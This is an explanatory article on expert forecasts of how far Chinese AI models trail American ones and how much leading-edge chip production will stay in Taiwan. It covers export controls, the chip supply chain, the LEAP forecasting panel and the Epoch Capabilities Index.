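# Expert forecasts of the US–China AI gap and of Taiwan's share of frontier chip manufacturing

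## The models, chips and export rules that the forecasts concern

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, places the United States and China far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Developers in both countries need large numbers of advanced chips, and most of the best ones are made in Taiwan, an island that China claims as its territory. Experts have therefore forecast how far Chinese AI models will trail American ones in the coming years and how much of the world's most advanced chip production will stay in Taiwan. To understand these forecasts, readers need some knowledge of what the models are, how chips are made and which chips American law allows Chinese companies to buy.

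### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2024 would not qualify in December 2026. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions and work through mathematics. In the United States, OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) make the strongest models, and Meta and xAI compete with them. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai. In April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's top models lagged the American frontier by several months or more (Chan 2026).

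A model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, adapt them and run the model on their own machines. Many of the top Chinese models are open-weight, as Chan notes, while most of the top American ones are available only through paid services. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore overlap a good deal with comparisons of Chinese and American models, but they do not measure the same thing.

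Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. In training, a program feeds the model text cut into fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters again and again so that the model predicts the next token better. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that reached customers in 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second on paper and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A single H200 would be busy for some 950 years, and 10,000 of them for about five weeks. (The model here is a made-up one with round numbers; leading developers mostly keep the real figures secret.)

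Running the finished model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great deal of compute, even though a single answer takes little. Developers also use compute for experiments. The think tank Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), counts training, deployment and experiments as three separate advantages of having more chips and expects them to reinforce one another, since experiments lead to better training methods.

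### One AI chip, from design to data centre

Much of the recent argument over export rules has been about the H200, a chip that Nvidia designs in California. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry for the H200 is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

TSMC builds the processor at its plants in Taiwan, on silicon discs called wafers. Machines project the pattern of each layer onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. This cycle repeats over many layers and takes several months. For the finest layers TSMC uses EUV lithography, which prints with extreme-ultraviolet light and requires machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. TSMC also supplies AMD and most other companies that design AI chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). A buyer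 who switches from Nvidia to an American competitor will therefore usually still get chips made in Taiwan. The same article cites a forecast that TSMC would hold about 73 per cent of the world's contract chip manufacturing in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 attributes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips to TSMC, according to Taipei Times (2026).

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor so that data travels only a very short distance. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and Micron also has memory plants in Asia. Memory speed can matter as much as processor speed, because a chip has to read all the parameters in use to generate each token. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read parameters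 that fill 100 gigabytes. It therefore cannot generate more than about 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. The H200 has the same processor as Nvidia's older H100 but better memory.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one AI chip. In TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries thousands of fine connections between them. A base links the assembly to a circuit board. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan too, and other Taiwanese packaging firms do some of it. Taipei Times (2024) reported a Taiwanese research institute's forecast that the island's packaging and testing firms would reach a record NT$700 billion of output in 2025, mainly because of demand for the technique.

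Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries, mount the finished chips in servers for data centres. Most of the data centres that matter for AI are in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An H200 therefore usually depends on American design, Dutch machinery, Taiwanese fabrication and packaging, and Korean memory before an American company uses it. Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend series are now made by Chinese foundries, which cannot buy EUV machines.

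### What "3 nanometre" means

Foundries sell their manufacturing processes under names such as "5 nanometre" or "3 nanometre", and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a processor, and a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Until around the turn of the century, the number roughly matched the length of a part of the transistor, and the industry has kept shrinking it since then by habit. On a typical 3-nanometre chip, neighbouring transistor gates are 45 to 50 nanometres apart, the closest wires are more than 20 nanometres apart, and no important feature measures 3 nanometres.

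Each company also picks its own labels. In 2021 the American chipmaker Intel renamed a version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7" without changing the transistors, arguing that it performed about as well as what competitors called 7 nanometre.

Any figure for Taiwan's share depends on which process labels are counted. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* includes a widely repeated figure that gives Taiwan 69 per cent of the world's logic chips (processors, as distinct from memory) from processes below 10 nanometres in 2022, and South Korea the remaining 31 per cent. That leaves nothing for Intel, which was by then producing Intel 7 chips in volume. Presumably the count used the old name for Intel 7, which labelled it a 10-nanometre process.

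A leading-edge chip is made with the newest processes in volume production, which in late 2026 are the ones TSMC sells as 3 and 2 nanometre. The H200 is no longer leading-edge, because TSMC makes it with a process from its older 5-nanometre family. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also uses that family, and only the newest generation, Rubin, uses 3 nanometre. Phone processors often use a new process before AI chips do. Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips and its share of AI chips are therefore different figures, even if both are high.

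### US export controls since 2022

Export controls are government rules limiting the sale of AI chips and chip-making tools to China. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the ban to the best machines of the previous type, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The present American system dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, restricted exports of advanced AI chips, equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories and items for Chinese supercomputers. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* lists two further measures. The first barred Americans anywhere in the world from helping Chinese plants make certain chips. The second, a set of new "foreign direct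 product" rules, extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can regulate a chip shipped from Taiwan to China even if it never enters the United States.

To decide which chips were too powerful, the bureau used a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a score of 4,992, above the bureau's threshold of 4,800. But the rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia slowed its chips' connections and sold the altered versions to China.

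A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped connection speed as a criterion and added a test of performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. This test covered smaller chips that a buyer might combine in large numbers. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, the licence requirement now also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies.

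In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added two more rules on foreign-made products, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. It issued two further measures in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging companies should make on advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the computing power that American firms could sell to most countries, as The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reported. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI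 Diffusion Rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

The largest loosening began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Sellers had to send samples to an independent American laboratory, keep shipments to China and Macau to no more than half of what they shipped to American customers, and certify that production for China would not take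 foundry capacity away from American orders.

American permission was not enough to ensure that the chips reached China, because the Chinese government was also limiting imports. Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that no Chinese firm had bought any, which he attributed to Beijing's wish to keep investment in its own industry (The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*). Sales began later, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At the reported price of around $27,000, that would pay for about 90,000 chips. On 17 November the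 company said that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing time in data centres abroad instead of buying chips. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that they know provides, or intends to provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. If the data centre will not say who its customers are, the law treats the exporter as knowing. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands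 of AI chips in some American data centres. Officials will decide case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may soon tighten the export rules further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These sales are already banned, but the administration can currently lift the ban by itself. Another bill would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the third, the MATCH Act, would restrict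 more of the tools that ASML and others sell to Chinese factories. None of the three was law on 5 December.

### The two forecast questions

One forecast concerns how far the best Chinese model will trail the best American one at a given future date, usually measured in months. The other concerns the share of the world's leading-edge chips that will still be made in Taiwan. It counts chips by where they are made, regardless of who owns the plant, so a chip from TSMC's plant in Arizona counts as American output. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks questions of this type in successive survey waves of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the general public. One recent wave covered security and geopolitics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a later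 wave from May and June 2026.

Compute links the two questions. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, and much of the American lead comes from chips made largely in Taiwan. How a fall in Taiwan's share would affect the AI gap depends on its cause. If TSMC shifts production to Arizona, Taiwan's share falls but American developers keep their chips. If Chinese foundries learn to make leading-edge chips in quantity, Taiwan's share also falls, but the extra compute goes to Chinese developers, who are behind. A war or blockade would also cut Taiwan's output, and the American companies that buy most of it would be among the first to run short.

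## What experts predict about the gap and about Taiwan's share

### How the LEAP panel forms its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in the summer of 2025. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel was launched because people argued a great deal about AI, but little research had mapped what experts and the public believed about its future, or why. At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, they answer a new wave of questions.

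The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and researchers at policy organisations. The institute chose them for their standing in those fields, which doesn't show that they forecast well. The superforecasters have shown that they forecast well, but they may not know much about AI. Neither group was chosen for its knowledge of chip factories, so many panellists are outside their field when they answer a question about Taiwan. The public group is mostly people who were especially active in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers so that the group resembles the US population, but they probably still follow the news more closely than most Americans.

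Suppose five panellists expect the best Chinese model to trail the best American one by 3, 5, 6, 9 and 20 months at the end of a given year. The median forecast is the middle answer, 6 months, while the average is 8.6. If the last panellist had answered 60 months instead of 20, the average would rise to 16.6 and the median would stay at 6. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 5 to 9 months.

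That range shows how much the panellists disagree with one another. LEAP also asks each panellist how unsure they are, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports both kinds of spread for the wave of November and December 2025. The typical expert was quite unsure about the market value of top AI companies per employee in 2026, with the median expert giving a 25 per cent chance of $13 million or less and a 25 per cent chance of $21 million or more. Panellists disagreed about a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 per cent of them by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent. A forecast of the capability gap can have a narrow interquartile range even though every forecaster is very unsure, if their middle answers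 are similar.

Neither experts nor superforecasters consistently predict faster AI progress than the other group. In the 2025 wave, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The following spring, the superforecasters expected faster progress on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

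The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also see whether they change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that runs up to ten. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and about three quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer. If the institute had surveyed different people each time, the change in respondents alone could have caused shifts of that size.

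A forecast also depends on the exact wording of its question. In a later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. Panellists can also misread questions, and a critic who writes as titotal argued that many had probably misunderstood one long LEAP question about the pace of AI progress.

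The order of the institute's list of recent waves suggests that the fifth, published on 23 February 2026, covered security and geopolitics. The institute's later posts mention the topic but give no medians for China or Taiwan, and the forecasts below come from outside the panel. A dispute about the fifth wave still helps in interpreting them. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group on AI's own forecasting ability, because their median answer had AI beating a human benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report gave a different impression. Many of those who chose early dates also wrote that the milestone would mean little, since the benchmark favours questions with plenty of data and gives AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts,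 but its point applies to other benchmarks too. Someone may forecast that a Chinese model will soon match an American one on a given test and still think the test misses most of what matters.

### Three developers in Beijing, January 2026

Chinese developers know how good their unreleased models are and how many chips they have, while outsiders have to guess. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company passing the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Lin's main reason was that American developers could devote a great deal of compute to research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), said at the same conference that the gap might be widening.

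Tang's remark went against Zhipu's commercial interest. The company had begun trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange that month, and a founder would normally want to tell investors that it could catch up with the Americans. But all three speakers worked for companies that wanted more chips and more support from the Chinese government, and saying that China is behind helps them argue for both.

Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before becoming chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, was more hopeful. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he said the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to electric vehicles and advanced manufacturing, where Chinese firms had quickly risen to the top. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions* adds that he counted electricity supply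 and infrastructure among China's advantages.

The comparison with electric vehicles is weakest on chips. A Chinese carmaker could buy nearly all the machinery it needed on the world market or have it made at home, but a Chinese foundry cannot buy an EUV machine at any price. Yao named lithography and the lack of a mature software ecosystem as the main bottlenecks. Yao also said China would have to bring AI into more businesses and shift resources from deploying models to basic research.

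Lin and Yao contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Yao said a Chinese lead was possible but gave no probability, which is consistent with Lin's one-in-five chance. They would disagree only if Yao thought a Chinese lead likely, say at 50 per cent or more. Both were also talking about Chinese companies overtaking American ones, so Lin's forecast would still be right if the gap shrank from seven months to one. Tang was describing where the gap was heading at the time. That view fits easily with Lin's and a little less easily with Yao's, since a gap that widens in 2026 may still close by 2030.

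In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese account of the gap, a paper by the political scientist Li Cheng and two co-authors. They compared the two countries in energy, chips, AI infrastructure, models and applications, and put the United States far ahead in chips and infrastructure and China ahead in energy and applications. They wrote that the gap in models was narrowing to "a manageable range", the opposite of the direction Tang described. They expected the American advantage to delay competitors in the short term but doubted that it would last. Because they gave no number, and "manageable" could mean two months or twelve, nobody will be able to check later whether they were right.

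### American estimates in months

Several American analysts do give numbers. According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive export controls. DeepSeek had recently surprised the industry with its R1 model, and Allen judged some of the company's innovations to be genuinely new and thought the gap had narrowed significantly. Allen still supported the controls as perhaps the best way to keep a small lead.

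Recorded Future (2025), an American company that analyses security threats, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind American ones. It relied on public rankings that, like chess ratings, score models by their wins and losses against one another. It thought China unlikely to surpass the United States on a sustained basis by 2030, but added that a breakthrough in algorithms or in AI agents could change the outlook for either country. Because the forecast concerns only a sustained lead, a Chinese model could lead for several weeks in 2028 without proving it wrong.

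The AI Futures Project, a small research group, reached the same range by writing a detailed scenario of the coming years, in which China lags by three to six months through 2028. In it, Chinese developers steal algorithmic secrets and finished model weights from American companies but never fully catch up. Many readers objected that the scenario underrated Chinese talent, infrastructure and companies. The group replied that it admired all three but that compute would be decisive, because American export controls deny Chinese developers TSMC's best chips.

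A scenario is a weaker kind of forecast than a panel's median, because it describes in detail one course of events that its writers find plausible, and they need not say how likely they think it is. The three-to-six-month lag is one of many assumptions in this scenario, and it depends on the claim about compute. If Chinese developers obtained many good chips, through imports, rented data centres or their own foundries, the group's own reasoning would imply a smaller lag.

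Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a much larger lead, of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if they act against the evasion of export controls and what it calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers train their own models on the outputs of American ones without permission. It argues that the United States has let Chinese developers stay close behind by allowing both. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to examine its argument closely.

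LEAP often asks experts for a pair of forecasts under different conditions, which shows how much the condition matters. In spring 2026, it asked how much Americans would report losing to cybercrime in 2031. The median expert said $46 billion if AI progress by 2030 was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, so rapid progress added $24 billion to the forecast. Anthropic gives a number for only one of its two scenarios. For the other, in which policy stays as it is, it says only that Chinese developers have so far stayed close behind. If "close behind" means about seven months, the average gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the two policies would have to add 5 to 17 months to the gap within about two years.

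Allen's limit of a year or two is almost the same as Anthropic's range. Allen considered this the most that very aggressive controls could achieve, but Anthropic expects it if the policy works. Anthropic may be more optimistic partly because it also counts on an end to unauthorised distillation, while Allen considered only export controls. Even so, Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months makes no allowance for the usual setbacks, such as smuggling, slow enforcement or a Chinese method that saves compute.

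### Forecasts about thresholds

Other forecasters ask whether a Chinese developer will reach a specific milestone by a specific date, rather than how large the gap will be. These questions are easier to settle because they don't require people to agree on which two models to compare.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for large global risks, gave a 73 per cent chance, with a range of 65 to 80 per cent, that a Chinese model would score 160 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by March 2027. The ECI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. The forecast might come from a rough extrapolation of past scores. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, a score of 136.6 and finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score would reach 160 in May 2026. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average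 since 2023, so the first Chinese score of 160 would come in December 2026. It would come in September 2026 with the shortest lag Epoch AI has recorded, four months, and in July 2027 with the longest, 14 months.

Sentinel's deadline therefore falls between the average case and the worst one, and 73 per cent is about what past lags alone would suggest. The forecasters seem to have assumed neither a sudden Chinese advance nor a collapse. The deadline is still a few months off, but American models' scores have lately risen faster than the 14-point line, so a Chinese model trailing by the usual seven months may well have reached 160 already.

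A "yes" would show that a Chinese model had reached 160, but not how far it was from the best American model. If the best American model scored 162 on the day a Chinese model reached 160, the two would be nearly level. If it scored 175, the Chinese model would be about a year behind, at the pace of 14 points a year.

In *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), the forecasting website Metaculus asked how far Chinese developers would lag behind Western ones in training a model with 10²⁶ operations. Training such a model would occupy 10,000 H200s for about 41 weeks. The median forecast was a delay of 11.6 months, with an interquartile range of 6.6 to 16.1. The forecasters gave about a 1 per cent chance that a Chinese developer would reach that scale more than a year before any Western one, and a 0.5 per cent chance that the delay would exceed five years. Only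 14 people took part, and the question closed in January 2025, so the forecasts don't account for later changes in export rules.

Their median is longer than the three to six months that the AI Futures Project and Recorded Future give, but both figures can be right. A developer with few chips has a strong incentive to find methods that get more out of each operation. If it succeeds, its models can trail by half a year in ability while its largest training runs trail by a full year in the number of operations they use. A company could also train a huge model badly and match the Americans in operations but not in ability.

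The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁷ operations. In December 2025 its forecasters gave an 81 per cent chance that an American developer would train a model of that size before June 2027, and a 55 per cent chance that a developer outside the United States would. If both figures are right, there is at least a 26 per cent chance that only American developers will have done so by then. The 55 per cent figure is an upper limit for China, because a developer in Europe or the Gulf would also count. It still looks high given Lin's description of Chinese companies as short of compute. Training such a model would take about 100,000 H200s running for 41 weeks, or the equivalent computing power from other chips.

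Leaderboard rankings are another possible threshold. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* discusses a prediction that a Chinese developer will overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chinese models had already entered the top five on broad leaderboards, and State of AI considers a visible lead possible. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that China has nearly closed the gap in LMArena scores. First place there would be a much smaller achievement than what Lin had in mind, because people may prefer an answer for its style or clarity even when another model is better at long and difficult work. It would also be compatible with Recorded Future's forecast, unless the Chinese model stayed in front.

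### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Forecasts of Taiwan's share come mainly from market researchers and industry bodies, who track the factories that companies plan to build. In late 2023, the Taiwanese firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 68 per cent of the world's capacity for processes labelled 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and forecast that this would fall to 60 per cent in 2027 (van Gerven, *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*). It expected the American share to rise from 12 to 17 per cent, with two foreign companies, TSMC and Samsung, owning more than half of the American capacity. Taiwan's share of capacity for the newer processes, which use EUV machines, was 80 per cent at the time.

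TrendForce's figures measure capacity, the number of wafers that factories could process. Actual output can differ considerably, because a new plant needs months or years to reach full production and may stand partly idle if customers prefer an older plant that makes fewer defective chips. A factory in Arizona adds to American capacity once its machines are in place, even if most customers still order from Taiwan.

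Yang Ruei-Lin of the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a research body backed by the Taiwanese government, expects Taiwan's chip industry to keep its lead until at least 2032, with the United States at 28 per cent of leading-edge production that year, Tom's Hardware reports. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, also forecasts 28 per cent for the United States in 2032, up from zero in 2022. It credits $400 billion of private investment that followed the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in America. Both figures very probably come from a 2024 projection by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, and the Boston Consulting Group. If so, they add no evidence to that projection. The association also represents companies that receive the subsidies.

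An American share of 28 per cent is compatible with a wide range of shares for Taiwan. If all the American gains after 2022 came at Taiwan's expense, Taiwan's share would fall from 69 to 41 per cent, and if they all came at South Korea's, it would stay at 69. The 2024 projection puts Taiwan at 47 per cent, a loss of 22 points in ten years. TrendForce's forecast implies a loss of 8 points in about four years, so both imply that Taiwan will lose roughly two points a year. Yang's statement is also consistent with the 2024 projection, which still puts Taiwan well ahead of the United States.

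The projection for 2032 covers every process below 10 nanometres. That was a fair definition of advanced manufacturing in 2022, but by 2032 some of those processes will be more than ten years old. TSMC has introduced its new processes in Taiwan and brought them to its foreign plants later. If it continues to do so, Taiwan could make less than half of all chips under 10 nanometres and still make nearly all of those that use the newest processes. A projection limited to the newest processes would show a smaller and later fall in Taiwan's share.

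Other forecasts concern companies and give little information about where chips will be made. In June 2025 Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC and now a director of the electronics manufacturer Hon Hai, predicted that TSMC would dominate for another decade, according to TVBS News' *TSMC to maintain dominance for next decade, expert says* (2025). Chiang could be right even if TSMC moved half its production abroad. Metaculus' *What percentage of Taiwan Semiconductor's employees will be located outside of Taiwan* (2025) covers a better indicator of location, the share of TSMC's staff who will be outside Taiwan and China at the end of 2029. However, only eight people had made forecasts, and staff numbers are an imperfect guide to the number of chips produced.

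On a related Metaculus question, forecasters give a 67 per cent chance that a Chinese foundry will hold at least 20 per cent of the global market before 2033. If this refers to contract manufacturing, where one forecast puts TSMC's share at about 73 per cent in 2026, that probability looks too high. If TSMC kept that share, a single Chinese foundry would need about three quarters of the remaining 27 per cent. It might get closer by selling huge numbers of simple chips for cars and household appliances, but this would not change Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips.

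These industry forecasts add up planned factories on the assumption that the plants will open and run, and none seems to account for a war or a blockade. The forecast of 47 per cent for 2032 is therefore best read as a forecast for a peaceful decade. A panel such as LEAP can do better in principle, because its members may include a small chance of disaster in their answers. But if each panellist saw a 5 per cent chance of a war that shut down most Taiwanese plants, their individual median forecasts, and so the panel's median, would barely change. Only a question about the lowest few per cent of outcomes would show the risk.

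### The forecasts side by side

The table leaves out forecasts without a clear measure. It also leaves out Brandt and Segal's survey, in which 350 foreign-policy experts looked ahead to 2035.

| Forecaster | Made | Measure | For | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | by January 2025 | Chinese delay in training a model with 10²⁶ operations | up to 2030 | median 11.6 months (interquartile range 6.6–16.1) |
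| Allen | March 2025 | American lead under very strict export controls | no date | one to two years at most |
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | sustained Chinese lead | 2030 | unlikely |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Chinese lag in a scenario | through 2028 | 3–6 months |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | a model trained with 10²⁷ operations | before June 2027 | 81% American, 55% non-American |
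| Lin | January 2026 | Chinese company passes the American leaders | 2029–2031 | 20% or less |
| Yao | January 2026 | leading AI company is Chinese | 2029–2031 | possible |
| Anthropic | 2026 | American lead if policy tightens | 2028 | 12–24 months |
| Sentinel | – | Chinese model with an ECI of 160 or more | March 2027 | 73% (range 65–80%) |
| TrendForce | late 2023 | Taiwan's share of capacity, 16/14 nanometres and below | 2027 | 60%, down from 68% |
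| Semiconductor Industry Association | 2024 | Taiwan's share below 10 nanometres | 2032 | 47%, down from 69% |
| Chiang | June 2025 | TSMC's dominance as a company | 2035 | continues |
| Metaculus | – | a Chinese foundry with 20% of the world market | before 2033 | 67% |

There is little conflict over whether China will take the lead. Lin's estimate of 20 per cent is close to Recorded Future's "unlikely", and the AI Futures Project's scenario keeps the US ahead for the duration of the lag it describes. Yao's optimism is in tension with these forecasts but does not contradict them. The two Metaculus and RAND questions about training runs measure effort, and Sentinel's measures a level of ability, so none of the three can confirm or refute a forecast of how many months the gap will be.

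Forecasters disagree most about the size of the gap in 2028. The AI Futures Project predicts three to six months, and Anthropic predicts 12 to 24 months. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about policy, and the two forecasts can be compared only if Washington tightens its rules. If it does and the gap is still under six months in 2028, Anthropic will have overestimated the effect of the rules. If the rules stay loose and the gap still grows to a year, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too low, though it may be right about the importance of compute. Tang and Li disagree about whether the gap was growing or shrinking in the first half of 2026, which can already be checked against model scores.

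Experts agree that Taiwan's share will fall. In both numerical forecasts, it falls by about two percentage points a year, but Taiwan remains the largest producer. Neither forecast shows how much of the newest production will move, because each counts the 2-nanometre process together with processes several generations older.

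## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The AI writer Alberto, in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, put the remaining gap at "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days", while the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated four months or more, with a best guess of six. They used much the same test results but disagreed about which results matter and how to convert a difference in scores into a length of time. Every forecast of the capability gap depends on both choices.

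### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. No single benchmark covers everything, the easy ones soon stop separating good models from very good ones, and few models have taken all of them. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works for AI. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

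score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a program looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 157 scores 67 per cent. Models with capabilities of 180 and 187 score 95.3 and 97.6 per cent. Both pairs are 7 points apart in capability, but their scores differ by 17 percentage points in the first pair and about 2 in the second.

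The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scores are estimates that change as new results come in. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7.

### The lag since 2023

Epoch AI converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding the latest American record-holder that was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that American model's release. Calculated for every day since 2023, the lag averages seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

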